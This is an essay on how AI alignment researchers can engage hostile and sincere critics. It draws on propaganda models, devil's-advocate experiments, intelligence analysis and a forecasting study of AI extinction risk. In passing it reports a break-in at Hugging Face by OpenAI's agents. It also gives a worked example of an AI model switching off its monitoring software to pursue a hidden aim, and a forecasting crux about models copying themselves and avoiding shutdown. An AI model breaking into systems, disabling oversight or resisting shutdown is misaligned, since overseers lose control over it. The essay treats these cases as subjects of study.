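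A movement that has faced real industry propaganda, as the tobacco-control movement has, is especially likely to mistake a friendly critic for a hired one. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he objected that anti-smoking groups were exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. By his own account in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, people on his side accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a policy-discussion email list.

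De Melo-Martín and Intemann think trust matters more than keeping bad dissent out. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism, so he consulted the dissenters, and the policy that followed led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. If he had trusted the mainstream scientists, the dissenters would have had little influence. Academics who already compare alignment research to a religion would be unlikely to trust the field more if its researchers drew up a list of critics to ignore.

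Miller thinks a better test is possible. He would reject dissent if it came from a politically illegitimate process, if acting on it would spread the risks unfairly, or if its standards of evidence were unworkable. He illustrates the last of these with an industry researcher who fed ladybirds genetically modified corn. Nearly all of them died after eight days. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe. We can see the flaw in this study without knowing the researcher's motives.

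Miller's condition about fairness is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks themselves. Some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS believe that the treatment causes the symptoms, so they think the treatment imposes the unfair risk. Miller would rely on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge. That resolves the HIV case, but in the dispute over AI, people disagree about which view that is.

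In *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner grants that people may wrongly disqualify honest critics, but still thinks somebody has to expose manufactured dissent. A researcher can address both concerns by disclosing that a company paid for a study and also responding to the study itself.

### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that for criticism to improve a community's knowledge, the community needs recognised public places for it, such as journals and conferences, and public standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must change their views over time in response to criticism. They should also give people a hearing because of their arguments rather than their power, although Longino allows for differences in expertise.

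These conditions are useful here because they apply to both sides. A critic who keeps repeating a claim without mentioning the published reply to it is not responding to criticism. An alignment laboratory also fails to meet them if it praises its critics but never changes an experiment in response, or if junior researchers stay quiet because a funder might object.

Longino's conditions work better as a check on how a community behaves than as a way of deciding which critics to exclude. Miller asks who should judge whether dissenters are ignoring criticism or have a genuine concern that nobody has addressed, and when a community may stop listening. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think that neither responding to criticism nor sharing the field's standards works as a requirement for being heard. A radical critic may reject some of those standards because they are the problem.

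### How true results can mislead

Hostile critics can mislead people without saying anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows this with a model based on the tobacco industry's campaign. In 1954 the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet emphasising research favourable to smoking, much of it by independent scientists.

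In the model, scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that the old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that it is better. In every round, those who favour the new treatment test it a fixed number of times, while the others use the old one and learn nothing. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

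The model also contains policy-makers, who run no tests. They begin sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy-makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. The policy-makers treat these results like any others.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment ten times, and it really works 55% of the time. About five of them will see fewer than five successes by bad luck alone. The table shows how confident a policy-maker would be after starting at 25% and seeing one round of average results.

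| Scientists the policy-maker hears | Without a propagandist | With a propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 20 | 71% | 9% |
| All 20 | 95% | 43% |

Policy-makers who hear from too few scientists can, over many rounds, become almost certain that the new treatment is worse, even while the scientists agree that it is better. The propagandist has influence partly because policy-makers may count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the effect was weaker but still there.

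Extra scientists don't necessarily help, because if policy-makers go on listening to the same number, the newcomers mainly give the propagandist more unlucky results to choose from. Larger studies do help. If each scientist ran 1,000 tests instead of ten, fewer than one in 1,000 would find that the new treatment failed more often than it worked. Alignment researchers could likewise run a model many times in each experiment. If they run it only a few times, a critic who wants to show that the model is safe, or that it is dangerous, will easily find a result to quote.

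Weatherall and colleagues also replace the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result on each side in every round. The policy-makers still move towards the truth, but usually more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. This supports turning down debates that give each side equal time whatever the balance of evidence.

The people who built this model knew which treatment was better. Alignment researchers don't have that advantage, so they can't assume that they are the scientists and their critics the propagandists. A safety group that publicised only the tests in which AI systems deceived people would be doing what the propagandist does, even if every test was sound. The model also needs repeated trials, so it fits arguments over how often AI systems misbehave much better than arguments over extinction.

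### When stubbornness helps

A related model gives a reason to keep difficult people around. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled communities of scientists with no propagandist and found that they can agree too quickly. If three researchers who are nearly undecided about the new treatment each test it ten times and share their results, there is about a 23% chance that it will fail in more than half of their 30 tests. All three would then switch to the old treatment, and with nobody testing the new one, no later evidence could correct the mistake.

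Suppose one of them had started out 95% confident in the new treatment. This person also follows Bayes' rule, but would need at least 15 more failures than successes before giving up, which is very unlikely in 30 tests. The stubborn researcher keeps testing the treatment, and the results can eventually bring the others back to it.

The idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers dates from the nineteenth century, but most doctors had dropped it by the time Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) uses this dispute to illustrate the value of what it calls sustained exploration.

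Stubbornness can go too far. Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, writes that diversity should not last so long that it prevents agreement. Researchers can preserve diversity by holding extreme starting beliefs or by sharing less information, but doing both leaves the community worse off than doing either alone. Weatherall and colleagues add that slow agreement helps only when the problem is hard, such as when the treatments are nearly equal or the studies are small. They also found that a long argument can help scientists while harming the public, because it gives a propagandist more time.

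Which model applies depends on what the critic does. Zollman's stubborn researcher is useful for running extra tests, not for disagreeing. A bad-tempered critic who keeps experimenting with an unfashionable approach to alignment is therefore worth having, but one who only repeats that the field is a fraud contributes nothing to this testing. Weatherall and colleagues' model is the better guide when a critic mostly selects other people's results for an audience that runs no tests of its own.

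### The backlash of September 2026

Both kinds of critic have been active in the dispute over AI. Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 drew 173 million views, and a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI followed almost immediately. President Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, found dozens of accounts that had pushed the attacks and sorted their posts into nine types. The types included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and attacking METR, the testing organisation. Every type became more frequent straight after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it, including Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

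Johnston has a side in this dispute, having founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. He also began by searching for the attacks, so his method can't show what share of all criticism comes from people with industry ties. A sudden rise in posts after a famous resignation could be coordinated or spontaneous. Johnston acknowledges that several frequent posters had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

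Some of the attackers had a point. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the break-in, replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the concerns about timing and funding well, but it doesn't settle whether people this close to the industry should police it. That question would be just as reasonable if everyone asking it worked for Andreessen Horowitz.

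Curi also quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who says many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in finding fault with other people's. But anyone can check the complaint by running the same test several times.

### Pressure on critics inside the field

Limited engagement can also become an excuse for silencing people. In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, published a paper arguing that their field lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it. They chose about half of its more than 20 reviewers for their likely scepticism, and published the 28th version.

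According to Cremer, some senior scholars privately told her and her co-author that they might lose funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. Some readers said their critique was unnecessary because the community already welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop its publication. Others thanked the two in private but didn't want their own names connected with the critique.

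But Cremer also wrote that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it, and that she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly that he was sorry and would like to fund more work of this kind. Cremer's account gives only one side, but fear of losing a grant can keep people quiet even if no funder would ever withdraw one. This is the atmosphere of fear that Biddle and Leuschner describe, except that here the critics were the ones who were afraid.

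Cremer and Kemp were courteous insiders who broadly shared the field's concerns. If even they met this much resistance, researchers could easily extend a rule for ignoring "hostile" critics to anyone whose criticism is unwelcome.

### The dispute with cybersecurity experts

By October 2026, AI safety researchers had also fallen out with potential allies in cybersecurity. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes the two communities clashing over how to control powerful AI and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

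Some of the trouble comes from vocabulary. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant describes translating between safety researchers, who talked about alignment, control and effects on society, and security professionals, who talked about compliance and threat models. The consultant's clients had little interest in long-term risks from very capable AI, but they worried about privacy and reputational damage, which often came from the same underlying problem.

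Even "AI security" can mean different things. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, written by the founder of an AI security company, explains that in 2021 the phrase referred to outsiders who try to manipulate a model. People who use it in 2026 often mean something else. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether a company takes AI security seriously while talking about different dangers, much as Latham and Erez meant different things by an "assigned goal".

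Better definitions won't settle who decides, because that is a dispute over authority. But alignment researchers would be foolish to limit contact with security experts because the argument has become unpleasant. Security engineers are especially well placed to check claims like LeCun's about the sandboxes.

### Answering claims and choosing partners

These cases suggest that researchers should judge claims on their merits and choose whom to work with by their conduct. A claim deserves an answer if it is specific enough to check, would matter if true and has not already had a good reply, regardless of who made it, who paid for it or how rudely they put it. One clear public reply is usually enough, and researchers can then point to it until somebody brings new evidence.

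Working with a critic takes a lot of time and trust, so the critic's conduct matters. Researchers can check whether a critic has corrected mistakes in public, discloses funding, describes opponents' views fairly and keeps to agreed procedures. Whoever leaked Team B's conclusions before the exercise had finished would fail the last test. A critic's political camp is a much worse guide. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides, and each of those camps is likely to include both people who keep their word and people who don't.

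This rule avoids much of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection. Researchers will still misjudge people, but those they misjudge will only miss an invitation to collaborate, and their arguments will still be heard. The same distinction works for abuse. A researcher can block somebody who sends threats while a colleague reads the messages and passes on any new argument.

An alignment laboratory could test the first half of the rule by logging every criticism it received for a year and splitting the criticisms at random into two groups. Staff would choose which criticisms to answer in the first group as usual. In the second, an outsider would remove names, affiliations and insults before staff chose. Independent reviewers would then count the real errors each group helped the laboratory find and the hours staff spent on each. If the second group didn't turn up more errors per hour, this part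 of the rule would have failed.

Testing the second half would take longer. Before each joint project, an outsider would score the critic's past conduct separately from their reputation and the harshness of their opinions. If conduct is a good basis for choosing partners, it should predict whether a project leads to a published result more accurately than reputation or harshness does.

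## Does the opponent have to be real?

Finding critics who keep to agreed procedures takes time, and some of alignment research's strongest critics don't want to work with the field. A laboratory could avoid these problems by assigning a staff member as a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whether or not they believe the objection. If devil's advocates work as well as sincere opponents, the field can supply its own criticism. Otherwise, it needs authentic dissent from people who hold the views they argue for, and has to accept the difficulty of working with them.

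The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it examined the evidence more carefully because of him. Nemeth has also run experiments testing whether a sincere critic helps a group more than an assigned one.

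### Sincere and assigned critics

In a study that began in 1998, participants in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low award and saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the supposed group members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award, sometimes as a personal opinion and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for the high award were the same in both cases.

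Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view. If alignment researchers react the same way, a laboratory that appoints a devil's advocate could become more confident in its plan without examining it properly.

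The participants in that study didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have made the objections easy to dismiss. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either still didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was saying, or knew she believed it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections every time.

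The participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any kind of devil's advocacy. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed her own case. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position, and because playing a role takes no courage.

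The "sincere" dissenter was also reading from a script, so the benefit came from what her listeners believed about her. A company could in theory get the same benefit from a secret actor, but once the staff found out, they would have reason to doubt every later dissenter. It would do better to find people who already doubt its plans and let them speak for themselves. If it made one of them the official devil's advocate, colleagues might stop taking that person's doubts seriously.

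### Dissent when there is a right answer

Neither the injury case nor the management problem had a correct answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. In their own experiment, 135 groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was clearly the best, but in 116 groups each student had only part of the information.

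| Candidate | Full record | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

All three students knew C's weaknesses, but each knew only three of C's seven strengths. They had to pool what they knew to see that C was best. Before the discussion, each student wrote down a preferred candidate, and the researchers used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. The remaining 19 of the 135 groups had all the information from the start.

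| Position before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Dissent helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, nobody mentioned any information, and the members chose the candidate they all liked. Alignment researchers could also gain from a critic whose conclusion is wrong, if the argument brings out facts that only one of them knows.

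But about three-quarters of the groups with only wrong opinions still chose the wrong pilot, so it helps a lot if one of the dissenters is right. Researchers usually can't tell in advance which critic that will be, so they have a reason to hear several. In a trial of the materials, 9 of 83 students picked C from partial information. At that rate, the chance that at least one member prefers C is 29% in a group of three and 50% in a group of six. Groups with three different opinions did no better than groups with two, so extra disagreement didn't help by itself.

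The benefit of wrong dissent only just reached statistical significance. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit; 12% of the groups with conflicting information chose correctly, compared with 24% of the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the conflicting information hadn't reliably produced conflicting opinions. In their own experiment, they couldn't decide at random who would prefer C. The students who did may have been better judges of pilots or better at arguing, which may explain some of the jump to 62%.

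All of these dissenters meant what they said, so the experiment can't show whether a devil's advocate would have done as well. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) made that comparison with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence helped to explain the difference, presumably because people become less sure of themselves and look harder when a colleague really disagrees.

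A group can also have both real dissenters and a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even put more into it. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Some groups had members who disagreed from the start, some had a devil's advocate, and escalation fell in groups that had both. Perhaps the devil's advocate made it easier for the real dissenters to object. A laboratory that has spent two years on a disappointing safety method might therefore appoint a devil's advocate to support the staff who already doubt it. But less escalation isn't always better, since a project that has gone badly may still be worth finishing.

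### Why the evidence on devil's advocates conflicts

A 2023 review of intelligence analysts' techniques concluded that research supports devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite older reviews that found assigned opposition improved group decisions. These findings seem to contradict Nemeth's, but they may address a different question.

Nemeth mainly compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. But a manager considering a devil's advocate may have no dissenters at all. A devil's advocate could easily be better than no opposition, even if a sincere dissenter would be better still.

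The researchers also measured different outcomes. Nemeth looked at how people thought and how many good ideas they had, while much of the research in favour of devil's advocates looks at whether groups decide or predict well. Suppose a safety report leaves out a failed test that one engineer remembers. A devil's advocate who makes everyone review the evidence line by line may bring it to light, even if nobody has an original idea. But if the whole team misunderstands how the model works, reviewing the same evidence again may not help, and they need somebody who sees the problem differently.

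Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also suggest that devil's advocacy may help because it gives the discussion a structure. In that case, a group might get some of the benefit without assigning anyone a role. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five women at Berkeley 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Groups told to debate and criticise one another's ideas produced more ideas than groups with no special instructions. Groups that followed the usual brainstorming rule against criticism didn't differ significantly from either of the other two. An instruction to debate is easy to try, but the researchers counted ideas, so the result doesn't show that it would help a laboratory find its mistakes.

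### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have also tried to do without an opponent. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts test their favourite explanation against its rivals on paper. They list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, often from −2 to +2. Finally, they add up only the negative ratings and choose the explanation with the least evidence against it.

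Suppose the software monitoring an AI model stops working during some tasks. The model may have switched it off to pursue a hidden aim, or the software may be faulty. The table gives invented ratings, along with invented probabilities of seeing each piece of evidence under each explanation.

| Evidence | Rating for hidden aim | Rating for fault | Probability if hidden aim | Probability if fault |
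|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stopped just before the model broke a rule | +2 | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| It stopped only during difficult tasks | +2 | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| It restarted when each task ended | +2 | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| The model reported the problem unprompted | −2 | +1 | 10% | 50% |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | | |

The technique wrongly favours a fault, because nothing counts against a fault and the analyst has ignored the positive ratings. The first three pieces of evidence are each three times as likely if the model has a hidden aim, and the last is five times as likely if there is a fault. If the pieces are independent, together they favour a hidden aim by 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 5, or 5.4 to 1. Someone who had thought both explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a hidden aim at 84%.

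A supporter could reply that a probability of 30% deserves a negative rating. With −1 in each of those three cells, the fault would score −3 and lose. But the answer then depends on what "consistent" means, and Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the technique doesn't define it.

In 2018 the two of them and Mandeep Dhami had tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned it and had to use it, while the rest could work however they liked. The analysts read about a man from an imaginary region with four tribes and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as whether he had a job), and how common each fact was in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities, assuming the facts were independent.

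Analysts who used the technique were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, and the others by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% among analysts who used the technique and 154% among the others. The technique made analysts much better at recognising which facts were most useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

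Simple arithmetic helped much more. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each makes it 100%. When the researchers corrected everyone's answers this way, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Some of this gain was mechanical, like Ana and Ben's when they met in the middle, and averaging random numbers reduced their error too. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order of likelihood, which averaging random numbers didn't do.

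Most of the reduction in error came from combining the estimates of just two or three people. An alignment team that wants a better estimate of some risk could ask three colleagues for separate estimates, make sure each person's probabilities add up, and average the results.

Real evidence is rarely as precise as it was in the tribe problem. In their 2020 experiment, Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and included claims from informants of varying reliability. There were no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with how they had said they interpreted the evidence. People who used the technique were no more consistent than those who didn't, and they also tended to count evidence that favoured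 neither explanation as if it favoured one.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes more mixed results. In a 2004 experiment, the technique made people less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional background in intelligence. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used various structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than those that didn't. The agencies had been training analysts in such techniques for years but weren't routinely measuring whether the techniques improved their work.

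### Devil's advocates after the 1973 war

American intelligence agencies became interested in assigned critics after they failed to predict the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. On 4 October, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, they had judged a major war unlikely. William Colby, the CIA director, concluded that the agencies needed some automatic way to challenge a consensus.

In January 1974 Daniel Graham, who later joined Team B, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Officials then spent most of the year studying whether to make the role permanent. Most of the senior managers they interviewed opposed it. Some said that devil's advocates drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. One asked what policy-makers should do with an objection that the agencies had no reason to believe. Nemeth's experiments later gave some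 support to the complaint about acting.

Richard Shryock, who led several inquiries into intelligence failures, thought that a devil's advocate could know less than the analysts, as long as the advocate had a different perspective and none of their preconceptions. This is close to the argument for a sincere outsider, but Shryock wanted to help analysts notice what they had overlooked, not to send policy-makers a rival view.

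The officials also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the arrangements least likely to have any effect. The leaders of an AI company might like devil's advocates for the same reason, since it is easy to thank a colleague for playing the part well and then change nothing.

In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal to have a senior officer argue against the consensus on especially important or controversial papers, but there is no record that he acted on it. The next year the agencies faced sincere opponents in Team B, but sincerity didn't make Team B's forecasts accurate. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA revived the idea of an internal challenger by setting up a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally.

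The 1974 study collected managers' opinions, so it can't show whether a permanent devil's advocate would have improved the agencies' judgment. A panel that looked at the question again in 1982 found a mixed record and recommended a trial on one or two subjects.

### Dissent inside AI companies

Nemeth thinks sincere dissent works partly because it takes courage. The risk a dissenter takes may help convince colleagues that the objection is serious, but if employers let the risk get too high, nobody will speak up.

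On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't explain exactly what the three had done.

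Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

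The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought safety required, and OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more strictly because these employees had been inconvenient. A company does need to trust the people who see its unreleased work.

Whatever happened, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may be unsure what they can safely say. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with outside evaluators, before an investigation starts, on what staff may tell them. If a company later accuses someone of breaking the agreement, a person outside the management chain could review the evidence. This wouldn't protect people who leak secrets carelessly, but it would make it harder to punish dissent while claiming another reason.

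Companies can also find out how much disagreement they already have. In the pilot experiment, students wrote down their choices before they heard anyone else's. Staff could do the same before a meeting about whether to release a model, sending their answers, with reasons and a risk estimate, to somebody who doesn't manage them. If several people have doubts, the meeting can start with those doubts. If nobody does, the company could invite an outsider who really disagrees. Like the stubborn researcher in Zollman's model, that person would have a reason to keep testing the question after everyone else had lost interest.

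## Does long engagement change minds about AI risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament left superforecasters and AI experts about as far apart as they began, and some readers blamed the format. Alexander, for instance, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 people on AI alone.

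### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning unusually well. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first candidates. The organisers also looked for people who would be pleasant to work with.

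The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics spent longer partly because the organisers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and because most of them also attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

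Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when the written discussion turned combative. Together, participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four into questions that took about an hour.

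The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humans went extinct, if the human population stayed below 1 million for at least a million years, or if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least that long.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
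| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. The project coincided with the reaction to GPT-4's release. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition, and one gave no reason. If these explanations are right, the discussions can account for at most three of the six changes.

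Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. The group's median forecast rose slightly, while its mean fell.

The two sides remained very far apart, and how much they converged depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9, and nearly all of that came from a fall in the worried group's median. In relative terms, the two sides moved about equally, and the worried group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

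### What an answer is worth

The organisers ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would make a substantial difference to the forecast. They used this measure to avoid cruxes about dramatic events that almost certainly wouldn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts have to average out to the original (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Anyone who expected their forecast to fall on average should already have lowered it.

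The average size of the change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. The study used a logarithmic measure instead, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a forecast *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), with base-10 logarithms. It is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. The value of information is how much the answer should reduce this uncertainty on average.

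| | Chance | Forecast of catastrophe | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.2442 |
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1009 |
| The crux doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.2642 |
| Average after the answer | | 25% | 0.2315 |

Learning the answer to the crux would reduce this person's expected uncertainty from 0.2442 to 0.2315, so the value of information is about 0.013. A perfect oracle that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.2442, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. In most cases, though, the answer would leave this person slightly less certain than before.

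The organisers chose this example because it matches what they found. The median person's best question was worth 5.3% of an oracle among the worried participants and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because when someone makes rough forecasts on more than 30 questions, the one that looks most informative will often be one where they happened to guess an extreme number.

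Sceptics could not have expected their forecasts to change much in absolute terms. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone with a very low forecast is therefore also predicting that alarming evidence probably won't turn up.

Six questions were uninformative about extinction risk to the median person on either side. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. People often argue about both as if they were relevant to that risk. Some of the other questions may have failed because of their wording. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources,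 but they found a question about four published demonstrations of this uninformative, partly because several participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

### The best shared crux

The most useful question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues found that for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, one of the two versions of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question.

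It still wouldn't reduce it by much. The study's example is the pair in the middle of the ranking, called Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Forecast now | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, from the worried group | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The gap between Blake and Yael would widen if METR found these abilities and narrow if it didn't. In both cases, the change would come mostly from Yael, because Blake would barely react.

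The organisers combined the pair's two probabilities of a yes into one, 22.17%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they measured the fall in disagreement on their logarithmic scale, got 5.35%, and reduced 22.7 by that percentage. By either calculation, the best crux they found lowers the expected gap by only about a point.

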